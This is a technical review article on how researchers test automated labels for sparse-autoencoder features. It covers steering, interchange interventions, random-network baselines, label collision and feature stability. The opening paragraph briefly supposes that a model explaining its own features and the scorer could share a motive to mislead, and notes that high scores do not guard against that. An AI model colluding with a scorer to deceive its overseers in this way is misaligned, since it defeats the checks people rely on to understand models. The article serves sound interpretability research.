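The most accurate explainer of a model's features may be the model itself, which is also the least independent one. In Li and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 8B described its own features better than Qwen3 8B described them after similar training, with average scores of 0.76 and 0.70. They take this as evidence that a model has some privileged access to its own workings, and advise checking such descriptions against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. All of these studies concern unintentional errors, and a high score does not protect against deception if the explainer and the scorer share a motive to mislead.

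## Do labels say what a feature does to the model's output?

Nearly all the tests so far compare a label with the texts on which a feature fires. Someone who wants to steer a model or explain one of its answers also needs to know how the feature affects the output. Researchers therefore distinguish between information a network encodes and information it uses. A network encodes information if an observer can read it from the activations, and uses that information if its output would change without it.

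Information can be readable from a model's activations without affecting its output, as Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) showed in *Amnesic Probing*. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. A simple classifier reading BERT's activations could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. The researchers then removed every direction that helped the classifier, until it did no better than 59%. BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing detailed part-of-speech information in the same way cut it to 12%, while removing as many random directions left it at 56%. Across six properties, the classifier's accuracy had almost no relation to how much BERT's predictions worsened after the removal. BERT may still have used phrase boundaries at an earlier layer,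 so the result applies only to the part of the network after the removal.

Individual neurons show a milder version of the same gap. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared three ways of ranking neurons by their relevance to grammatical properties such as tense. The ranking that best identified neurons the model used was not the best for reading the property from the activations, though the information the model used overlapped with the information that could be read.

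Because the explainer sees only texts and activations, a label written from firing examples concerns only what a feature encodes.

### Two features that always fire together

Better examples or a better explainer wouldn't fix this. Suppose features A and B always fire together and with the same strength, but only B affects the rest of the model. A's firing then predicts the output as well as B's does, yet removing A wouldn't change the output. More text wouldn't show which feature has the effect, because neither ever fires without the other.

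Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, proved a general version. Let F be the function that turns a vector of activations x into some output, such as the log-probability of an answer. Let ζ be a direction along which the activations never vary in the data, and x₁ any activation vector that does occur. Now define a second function:

F′(x) = F(x) + ζᵀ(x − x₁)

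F and F′ agree on every activation vector in the data, so any statistic based on firing and output is the same for both. But an intervention that adds u to the activations changes F′ by ζᵀu more than it changes F. If u moves the activations in a way that the data never do, this difference can be any number, depending on ζ, so the observations don't determine even whether the effect is positive or negative. A label based on firing examples doesn't determine this either, because the examples would be the same under F and F′.

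The proof concerns what firing data alone can establish. Anyone with access to the model can estimate the effect of a small intervention from the gradient of F, which takes one backward pass per prompt. Guo and colleagues tested this by setting single features to zero in four models. When the output changed, the gradient predicted the direction correctly in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear fit to the feature's activity. The fit scored below 50% partly because it used only the last token, so it predicted no change for features that fired elsewhere, which the researchers counted as wrong.

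One of their examples uses the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", to which Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A recent statistical method called FDFI had picked out 39 features associated with the task and ranked them by importance. Removing the first barely changed the probability. Removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this altered the activations only a quarter as much as removing the first did. So the 23rd feature had been lowering the probability of the correct answer. The researchers chose this example after seeing their results, and it may not be typical.

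### Copying a neuron's value into another run

Huang and colleagues, who had tested how well OpenAI's labels predicted firing, also tested whether GPT-2 XL used the neurons in the way their labels suggested. They illustrate the method, called an interchange intervention, with a neuron whose label is about years:

1. Choose a task that depends on the label's concept and that the model always gets right, such as completing "The year after Y is".
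2. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
3. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but overwrite that neuron's activation with the recorded one and leave everything else alone.
4. Read the answer. If the neuron carries the year to the output, the model should now write 2001. If it still writes 2024, the neuron doesn't do this job.

Huang and colleagues chose six concepts for their tests that together cover 27% of OpenAI's labels: numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, time expressions and plurals. Each concept had two tasks, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital, and each task had 256 pairs of sentences. The score was the share of pairs in which the answer changed as predicted.

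Because a concept may be spread over many neurons, the researchers also swapped groups of them, from 1% of a layer up to all of it. They chose the groups by how well the neurons' labels matched the concept, by how closely the neurons' activations tracked the concept's words, or at random. Groups chosen by label did about as well as random ones, except for numbers, where they did better. Groups chosen by activation did far better than both. In the first layer, swapping the 20% of neurons whose activations tracked the words most closely produced 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. The researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

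The single-neuron result is weak evidence against any particular label, because if hundreds of neurons share the information, the model can still produce the old answer after one is overwritten. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence against the labels. The activation-based choice, like the labels, relied only on firing, and it still found neurons that mattered. So the firing data contained a useful clue about which neurons the model used, and GPT-4's labels lost it, probably in part because many of them were inaccurate even about firing. The activation-based groups also had an advantage, since the researchers picked them using the test sentences.

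All of these units were neurons in GPT-2 XL, many polysemantic, so the result may not hold for SAE features. In the Anthropic experiment that asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, replacing a Texas feature with a California one did change the answer, as one would expect from their labels.

### Scoring a description of the effect

For SAE features, Paulo and colleagues built a second pipeline that describes effects. They turn a feature up at the end of ten prompts and show the explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, the tokens whose probability rises most. The explainer writes a label for what the feature promotes. Then the subject model continues 30 other prompts by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature turned up. The intervention score is

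S = average of [log p(z | i) − log p(z | g)]

where z is the label, i is the text written with the feature turned up and g is the normal text. The probability p comes from a scorer that reads each text followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of" and judges how likely the label is to come next. For example, if the label has a probability of 0.02 after the altered text and 0.005 after the normal one, that prompt contributes log 4, or about 1.39.

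A strong enough push would make almost any feature look interpretable, because the model would repeat one word and a label naming that word would score well. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at equal strength, which they measure by how far the intervention shifts the model's predictions for the next token:

σ = average of Σₜ p(t) log [p(t) / p′(t)]

σ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the normal probability of each token t, p(t), and its probability under the intervention, p′(t). It is zero if the intervention changes nothing. The researchers adjust the push on each feature until σ is within about 10% of a chosen value. At equal strength, SAE features scored higher than features from an SAE with random weights, and real labels scored higher than shuffled ones.

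At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, meaning that features with low fuzzing scores tended to have effects that were a little easier to describe. The correlation disappeared at layer 41 and in the early layers, where all intervention scores were low. Fuzzing scores are for labels written from examples of the feature firing, while intervention scores are for separate labels written from its effects. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a label with a high fuzzing score misdescribes the feature's effect.

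The reputation feature, an output feature from the same layer, shows why a low score can mislead. It fires where the next word is likely to relate to reputation. To describe those places from the text alone, an explainer would have to work out what Gemma was about to write, which means imitating much of Gemma's computation. The feature's low detection score reflects that difficulty, even though it is easy to notice that the altered text is full of words about reputation. Paulo and colleagues expect such cases to matter more as models become more capable, because the patterns that activate features may become harder to describe while some of the features' effects stay simple.

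### Labels written from the output

A label can score well on every test of when a feature fires and still omit what the feature does to the output. One feature in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and it promotes the concept of war, in phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". A label that mentioned only competitive business could score well but would omit that effect. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's manual audit, seven of 50 labels described an output feature by its input.

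Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways of labelling features by their output that need little compute. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. The explainer then receives the 50 tokens with the highest resulting scores and the 50 with the lowest. This projection takes one multiplication and no input text, but it ignores anything that later layers do with the feature. The second method intervenes in the model, turning the feature up on 32 random prompts, and records which tokens' scores change most.

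They compared these labels with ordinary ones on two tests. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the first five had the higher average activation. For the output test, the subject model wrote three sets of texts, each with a different feature turned up. A judge had to pick the set that matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. (The faithfulness measure in FADE also concerns a feature's effect on the output.)

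Labels written from firing examples usually scored higher on the input test, and labels written from the model's output usually scored higher on the output test, by 15 to 30 percentage points in some cases. Combining the two kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests. The output test was hard for every method, with best results of about 66% for SAEs trained on the activations that pass from layer to layer and 45–50% for SAEs trained on the output of one component within a layer. Even with a good description of a feature's effect, the judge therefore often failed to identify it among three candidates, though some of the errors may be due to the judge itself or to the steering.

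The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features:

| Relation between the labels | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| The output label is a broader version of the input label | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

The comparison covered only features whose labels had passed both tests, so both descriptions of each feature were reasonably good. Even so, the two labels were similar for fewer than half of these features. For one feature, the firing examples suggested political events and milestones, while the promoted tokens were words for days, weeks and months.

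Output-based labels can also help when a feature has no firing examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that Neuronpedia listed as never firing and built prompts from the tokens and descriptions that the output methods gave. They found at least one activating prompt for 576 of the features. For 423 of these, a prompt with only a start marker and a single token was enough.

Whether a label written from firing examples also describes the feature's effect on the output depends partly on the layer. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives each feature an input score and an output score. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the feature's direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest firings that fall on those tokens. The output score measures how much turning the feature up raises the most prominent of those tokens after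 the neutral words "In my experience,". In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third tended to show the reverse, and those in between scored low on both. Few features scored high on both.

A layer-8 feature that fires on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word were "primary". The model does use the feature, but the label "primary" describes when it fires much better than it predicts the effect of steering with it. A layer-22 feature for hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

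This affects anyone who picks features for steering by their labels. On the steering benchmark AxBench, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average result from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. The paper's reported two- to threefold improvement is relative to lower figures from an earlier study. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 at both layers.

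### Steering at more than one strength

A common way to confirm a label is to turn the feature up once and see whether the expected concept appears. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found that the result can depend on how far the feature is turned up. In Qwen3 1.7B, they studied a feature whose strongest firings suggested it was about an AI's disclaimers about itself. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Turning the feature up far enough removed the disclaimers. At half that strength, the model adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those samples were fully coherent. Turning down a disclaimer feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result, as the model began to speak as "we".

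They also found three Qwen features that they could suppress one at a time without harming recipes or instructions for changing a tyre. When they suppressed all three at once, 7 of 72 texts had sentences with placeholders instead of content, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they pushed equally hard in random directions. A feature may therefore contribute even when removing it alone seems to do nothing, because other features make up for its absence.

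A feature's effect can also vary with the text. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) proposes measuring how consistent a feature's effects are across contexts, and cites earlier findings that steering sometimes has the opposite of the intended effect. A label such as "promotes words about reputation" is therefore a claim about some range of steering strengths and prompts.

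### Features for reasoning

The difference between what a feature encodes and what it does is most important for labels that name a process. Calling a feature a "reasoning feature" suggests that the model uses it to reason, but the feature may respond only to words common in written reasoning, such as "wait" and "therefore".

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the ICML version of their work on falsifying such labels, uses a simplified model to explain why an SAE might favour the words. Suppose reasoning adds two things to the activations. One is a cue of size 1 along a single direction. The other also has a typical total size of 1, but spread over 1,000 directions, because people can phrase the same reasoning in many ways. An SAE's sparsity penalty shrinks every component by a fixed amount, say 0.1, and sets anything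 smaller to zero. The cue shrinks to 0.9. The other components are typically about 0.03 each, so nearly all of them vanish, and by the paper's formula less than 0.2% of their combined squared size remains. The simplified model assumes an SAE with ideal directions and leaves out how training finds them.

The experiments covered 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each, the researchers took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text. They inserted a few of each feature's strongest tokens or short phrases into ordinary text and measured how many standard deviations its activation rose. They counted a rise of at least 0.8 as large and one between 0.2 and 0.5 as small. Across the combinations, between 45% and 90% of the features showed at least a small rise. A small rise was easy to reach, because the researchers used each feature's best result from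 several ways of inserting tokens. In the 14 combinations that used the three main models, between 23% and 66% of the features showed a large rise.

For those 14 combinations, Gemini 3 Pro then spent up to ten rounds per feature looking for counterexamples to the labels of 248 features that had passed the first test. It wrote text that contained no reasoning but was meant to make the feature fire at half its maximum or more, and it paraphrased reasoning so that the feature would fall below 5% of its maximum. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases like "We are given".

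The strict standard partly explains the result of zero out of 248. A few counterexamples are enough to reject a feature, and many labels for simpler features would fail in the same way, such as "belt" for the feature that fires on "under someone's belt". The study gives good reason to reject the claim that these features fire on reasoning as such, but it provides less evidence about whether the model uses them when it reasons.

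Ma and colleagues tested that question more directly in a small steering experiment, amplifying each of the top three features at one layer of Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with it. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it was 37.9% without steering and 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% with it. The paper's abstract calls these changes minimal, but 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the intervention probably damaged the model's ability to answer at all. Amplifying almost any feature too strongly could cause such damage. Ma and colleagues don't treat steering as a reliable test in either direction, since amplifying a feature for "wait" might change how the model writes, and even its accuracy, without the feature representing any reasoning. They also leave open the possibility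 that the model spreads its reasoning over many features, in which case no single label could describe it.

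## Does a well-labelled feature have to be something the model learned?

Experiments that steer or remove features take a lot of work, so for most features a reader has only a label and perhaps a score. A feature that fires consistently on surnames may reflect something the model learned about surnames, or it may reflect a pattern in the input text that the SAE picked up. Researchers can check using a null model, a deliberately meaningless comparison that a sound test should score low, such as a network that has learned nothing. If features from that network also get good labels, a good label is not evidence of learning.

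### Labels for an untrained network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. They used Pythia, a family of research models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

- the trained model
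- the model as it was before training began
- a version with random numbers in place of all the trained weights, matched to them in mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place (an embedding is the vector that stands for a token at the model's input)
- a control with the trained weights but with fresh random noise instead of each token's embedding, so that a word never has the same vector twice.

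For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 randomly chosen features and scored the labels with EleutherAI's tests. The trained and random versions had similar fuzzing and detection results at every model size, and far better ones than the noise control. The paper presents its averages as plots, but it prints fuzzing scores for a few randomly sampled features of the largest model. These are the AUCs for ten features of each version, two from each of five layers between 0 and 16:

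| Version | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Noise control | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

With so few features, the gap between the first two rows could be chance, but chance can't explain how far both are from the control. The trained model's features were also harder to label in its later layers, where six additional features averaged 0.75.

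One feature in layer 12 of the random network got a label that begins "References to physical body parts or objects held in the hand" and scored 0.92. The feature fires on the token "hand", which is part of the phrase "on the other hand" in three of the five examples printed with it. Layers of random weights cannot distinguish a body part from a figure of speech, so the explainer supplied the physical meaning. The scorer could still pick out the right passages because the label contains the word "hand".

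### Why random weights leave words recognisable

Each layer of a transformer adds to a running total that starts as the token's embedding. Even if the layers add random quantities, the total still depends on the token, so "hand" produces similar activations wherever it occurs. An SAE can find the direction those activations share. In the noise control, the activations don't depend on the token, and the labels do no better than guessing even though the layers are fully trained.

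Heap and colleagues use a simple model to explain why random processing needn't destroy such patterns. Suppose that an input vector x is a mixture of a few items from a long list:

x = Dz + ε

Here z records how much of each item is present and is mostly zeros, the columns of D give each item's direction, and ε is a little noise. A random weight matrix W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The directions change from D to WD, but z stays the same, so the output is still a mixture of a few items from the same list. Text fits this description well, since any passage contains only a few of the words and subjects that exist. An SAE trained on the output can therefore recover items that were already in the text.

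Real networks also contain non-linear steps, which the equation leaves out. In toy experiments, small untrained networks preserved the sparse pattern of their inputs and sometimes seemed to sharpen it. They also gave fairly sparse outputs when the input was noise, so random networks may add some sparse structure. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in their main results. To produce a label, an explainer needs both sparse structure and firings that correspond to something in the text.

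### Features that fire on many different words

Anthropic had tried random weights in 2023, on a model with a single layer, and found that its features did differ from those of a trained model. Many of the random model's features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". The rest fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and the Anthropic researchers couldn't find interpretations that made much sense. They concluded that training had given the model richer structure than the text alone would produce. Commenters recalled this test in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the first version of Heap and colleagues' paper, and one suggested that the automatic scores miss the difference because single-token features are the easiest kind to label.

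Heap and colleagues' own data support that explanation. They measured how widely each feature's firing spreads over the vocabulary:

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation, over its strongest examples, that falls on token t. This quantity, the entropy, is zero if the feature fires on only one token and rises as the firing spreads over more of them. In the trained models, entropy increased with depth. In the random ones it stayed low. Among the features printed for layers 12 and 16 of the largest model, the four from the trained version have an average entropy of 0.39, and the four from the random version with trained embeddings have an average of 0.05.

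Only the trained model had features with both high entropy and good scores. One of them, in layer 20, fires on parts of many different surnames and has an entropy of 0.64 and a score of 0.90. In the random networks, labels tended to get worse as entropy rose. High entropy alone isn't a sign of learning, because the noise control had it too.

So a good score is better evidence of learning when the feature fires on many different words than when it fires on one. But a feature that fires on only one word may still have been learned. A trained model might have a feature that fires on "record" only in the sporting sense, which would take some learning. Its entropy would be zero, like that of a random feature that fires on every "record". Telling the two apart would take test passages that use the word in its other senses.

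### Random parts inside the SAE

Heap and colleagues changed the model but kept the SAE method. Other researchers have compared a trained model's SAE with cruder baselines. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues found that labels for their SAE features scored higher than labels for the baselines they tried, even when they tested the labels only on randomly chosen text. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built baselines that are harder to beat.

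Most current SAEs have two separate sets of weights. The encoder determines when each feature fires, and the decoder holds the direction that each feature contributes to the rebuilt activation. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with either the encoder or the decoder frozen at its random starting values. In a third version, with a "soft-frozen" decoder, each decoder direction could move during training, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or more (1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle).

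GPT-4o mini labelled 200 features from each SAE. For each feature, it then judged 50 passages that activated it and 50 random ones that didn't. The fully trained SAE had an average score of 0.90, and the soft-frozen one about 0.88. One of the soft-frozen features was for expressions about future events and deadlines, which doesn't seem like a product of chance.

The soft-frozen SAE also matched the trained one on a test of causal editing. In that test, the researchers transfer feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit should make the model place Paris in Japan while leaving other facts alone, such as the language people speak there. The score is the average of the two success rates. These are the results for one type of SAE at layer 12, with explained variance as a measure of how well each SAE rebuilds the activations (1 is perfect):

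| SAE | Explained variance | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 |

An edit that changes nothing would score 0 on the first half of the test and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. So the two fully frozen SAEs did rather poorly, and only the soft-frozen one kept up. At a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54, including a frozen one that explained none of the variance. The scores there are similar because no SAE could do the task.

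The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it may sound, because each feature can lean a long way towards whatever is useful. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with a direction at right angles to the start, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that these features have practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with an arbitrary true direction, but a feature can pick up much of the same information without coming that close.

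For labels, the encoder matters more than the decoder, because a label describes when a feature fires. Both decoder baselines have fully trained encoders, so their firing patterns were learned from Gemma's activations, and it isn't very surprising that they are easy to describe. Freezing the encoder makes the firing patterns random, apart from a learned threshold. Label scores fell a long way when this was done, with only about 30% of features scoring above 0.7. The label test can therefore be used to distinguish a trained SAE from one with random firing patterns, but not to check whether the decoder directions are right.

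In a separate experiment on artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 known features into vectors of 100 numbers, with some features far more common than others, as in real text. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore rebuild its input fairly well even when most of its features aren't the ones that produced that input.

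Paulo and colleagues' intervention scores also distinguished a trained SAE from a completely random one, which is consistent with the low editing scores of the fully frozen SAEs. A soft-frozen SAE would be a harder comparison for intervention scores too.

### What follows when two groups score alike

The random-network result concerns average scores and supports only a narrow conclusion. Suppose 85% of learned features and 80% of unlearned ones get a label that passes some test. If a reader initially thinks a feature is equally likely to be learned or unlearned, and its label passes, they should put the probability that it was learned at 0.85/(0.85 + 0.80), or about 52%. The Bayesian model of unreliable sources uses the same reasoning.

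The features of trained models may still be real. A test that can't separate two groups gives no reason to believe that they are alike, and the entropy measurements show that features from trained and random models differ. Heap and colleagues deny that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. Both teams want researchers to routinely report results for random baselines. A score of 0.90 would be decent evidence that training matters if the random baseline were 0.55, but hardly any if it were 0.88.

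### A hundred and one features called "plural nouns"

Even if training did produce a feature, its label may fit many other features equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this collision and measures it in a public set of 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, labelled by human experts. The features have only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" appears 101 times, and 82% of the features share their label with at least one other.

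McCann also calculates how much a label narrows down which feature it belongs to. Picking one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722 = 9.5 bits of information. If nₐ features share label a, someone who knows only the label still lacks log₂ nₐ bits, and the average over all N features is

Σₐ (nₐ/N) log₂ nₐ = 2.85 bits

So the labels supply 6.65 of the 9.5 bits, or 70%. The missing 2.85 bits amount to choosing among about seven equally likely candidates.

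These figures depend heavily on where the features came from. Researchers gathered them largely while studying how models handle grammar, and the fifteen most common labels are all grammatical categories or the pronouns "he" and "she". "Plural nouns" alone accounts for (101/722) × log₂ 101 = 0.93 missing bits, about a third of the total. A sample that covered the models' whole range of subjects would probably have fewer repeated labels.

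The count also pools two models and many layers. Those 101 features come from 18 different places in the networks, and 60 of the 106 repeated labels occur in more than one layer. It isn't surprising if a model represents plural nouns at several stages of its processing, and the repetition isn't necessarily a fault in the labels. A shared label can mislead someone who searches for "plural nouns" and takes the first result, or who reads in a paper that a model uses "the plural-noun feature". It doesn't confuse someone looking up a particular feature in a directory, because they already know its model, layer and number.

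Some features share a label because the label leaves out details that distinguish them. The experts added notes to 70 features, and over half the notes contain a qualification such as "mostly" or "except". According to the notes, one of the features labelled "plural nouns" responds only in algebra, another only in scientific contexts, and a third in several languages. Directories of automatic labels usually have no such notes.

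McCann expects automatic labels to collide at least as often but has not measured this. Exact repeats could easily be rarer, because automatic labels are often longer and vary in wording, but that wouldn't make the labels more specific. "Plural nouns" and "nouns in plural form" are worded differently but fit the same features.

### Telling a feature from its neighbours

McCann argues that the usual scores can't detect collision. If two features have the same label and fire on exactly the same test passages, any score that depends only on the label and on where the feature fires must be the same for both. A high score therefore can't show that the label belongs to one of them and not the other.

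The proposition is true, but it applies only to features that fire on exactly the same text. No description of when two such features fire could distinguish them. They might still differ in layer or in their effect on the output, which only a different kind of label would capture. Features that share a label usually fire on somewhat different text. If one fires on plurals in algebra and another on plurals in science, "plural nouns" is too broad for both, and a test with enough near misses would lower both scores. In cases like this, collision overlaps with the problem of broad labels, although McCann presents the two as independent.

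McCann's proposed remedy, discrimination scoring, tests a label directly against similar features:

1. Find the k features whose firing overlaps most with that of feature f, as measured by IoU.
2. For each neighbour g, choose pairs of texts. In each pair, f fires on the first text but g does not, and g fires on the second but f does not.
3. Give the scorer the label for f and ask how likely the feature is to fire on each text.
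4. The score is the share of pairs in which the scorer rates the first text higher, averaged over the neighbours.

Cunningham and colleagues' separate features for the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't" show how this would work. If the first feature is labelled "apostrophes", the label gives the scorer no basis for choosing "I'll call" over "I don't know". With the label "apostrophes before 'll'", the scorer should choose correctly every time. McCann expects the vague label to score about 0.5, but the formula gives no credit for ties, so the label would score 0 if the scorer rated both texts equally. Counting a tie as half, as AUC does, would fix this.

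This control is much harder to beat than a shuffled label, but McCann estimates that with eight neighbours and four pairs for each, it takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a detection score. McCann gives no results for it, so we don't know how many existing labels would pass.

Another proposal, which takes less work, divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would drop to 0.009. This seems too crude to be useful, because the result depends on how many features are in the collection, and slightly rewording each label would avoid the penalty.

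### Training the SAE again

Discrimination scoring treats the features as fixed. But SAE training starts from random numbers set by a seed, and a different seed can lead to different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the features of the two SAEs to maximize overall similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two encoder directions and between the two decoder directions.

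The two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. For larger SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer, and about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger SAEs and more active features per token reduced it. Some older SAE designs were more consistent. Earlier studies of small SAEs on GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features were shared.

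Features that appeared in more of the SAEs had higher detection scores on average, but many that appeared in only one also had good labels. One was labelled as abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the label scored 0.87. The feature paired with it in the other SAE, which was trained with a different seed, had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and a label about characters inside longer words. A reader who saw only the first SAE might conclude that Pythia has a unit for that kind of citation, although the other SAE had no such feature.

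In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem with 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features reappeared either in nearly all of them or in almost none.

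Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, because the unstable features are less active. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to the rebuilt activations and to GPT-2's predictions.

A feature's label is some evidence of whether the feature is stable. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the labels for unstable features and 32% of those for stable ones. From the label alone, GPT-5 could tell whether a feature was stable with 88% accuracy. So a label about word fragments, even an accurate one, is a reason to suspect that the feature would disappear if someone retrained the SAE.

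An unstable feature may still reflect real structure in the model's activations. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different SAEs lie in much the same region of activation space, though the individual directions differ. Suppose a model's activations vary along three perpendicular directions, and one SAE has a feature for each. Another SAE could cover the same three-dimensional region with different directions. A direction midway between the first three has a cosine of 1/√3, or 0.58, with each of them, so it would count as a new feature even though it lies entirely within the region the first SAE had found. In such a case the region may well be real, but a label on any one feature describes a direction that the SAE arrived at by chance.

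Stability also depends on how many features an SAE allows to fire at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that after a billion tokens of training, about 64% of features were stable in SAEs with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Six statistics from a single training run predicted, with an AUC of 0.87, which features would be stable, so a directory could flag doubtful features without training dozens of SAEs.

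A feature that reappears whenever the SAE is retrained still doesn't have to be something the model learned. Retraining the SAE only tests whether the feature depends on the SAE's starting point. To test whether it depends on the model's training, researchers can compare the model with a random network. The feature that fires on "hand" in Heap and colleagues' random network might well reappear with every seed, because the word is in the text each time.

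### Finding the odd passage out

Many of these comparisons rely on label scores, which depend on both the explainer's skill and the feature. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, therefore do not use labels. They count a feature as interpretable if people who have seen some examples can tell which other passages make it fire, even if no one can describe the pattern.

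In the main test, the judge sees five short passages. The feature fires on four of them, with the relevant tokens marked. The fifth, the intruder, comes from text that makes other features fire and has random tokens marked. The judge has to find the intruder, and guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

The two researchers took the test themselves on 105 features of a small model, SmolLM2 135M, and were right 64% of the time. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on only one in seven. Their accuracy rose to 78% when the passages came from the strongest tenth of firings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features had a correlation of 0.83 with theirs, so a language model can do most of the testing, though it usually scored somewhat lower than they did.

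The human intruder scores correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing scores and 0.48 with detection scores. Fuzzing therefore seems to reflect how clear a feature's pattern is, at least when the marks are visible. The correlation with detection may be weaker because the scorer doesn't see which tokens matter.

A second test takes much less computing power. It uses a small model to turn passages into vectors, then checks whether a new passage on which the feature fires lies closer to other such passages than to passages on which it doesn't fire. The test's correlation with the human scores was 0.78 after the researchers trained the small model on similar examples, and 0.42 without that training. They took these examples from features whose labels scored above 0.7 on fuzzing and detection, so the test isn't entirely independent of labels.

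Paulo and Belrose's tests can show that a feature has a recognisable pattern even when its label is poor, which helps distinguish a bad explainer from an obscure feature. But they don't show where the pattern came from. If four passages had the word "hand" marked and a fifth had a different word marked, anyone could pick out the fifth, whether or not the network had been trained.
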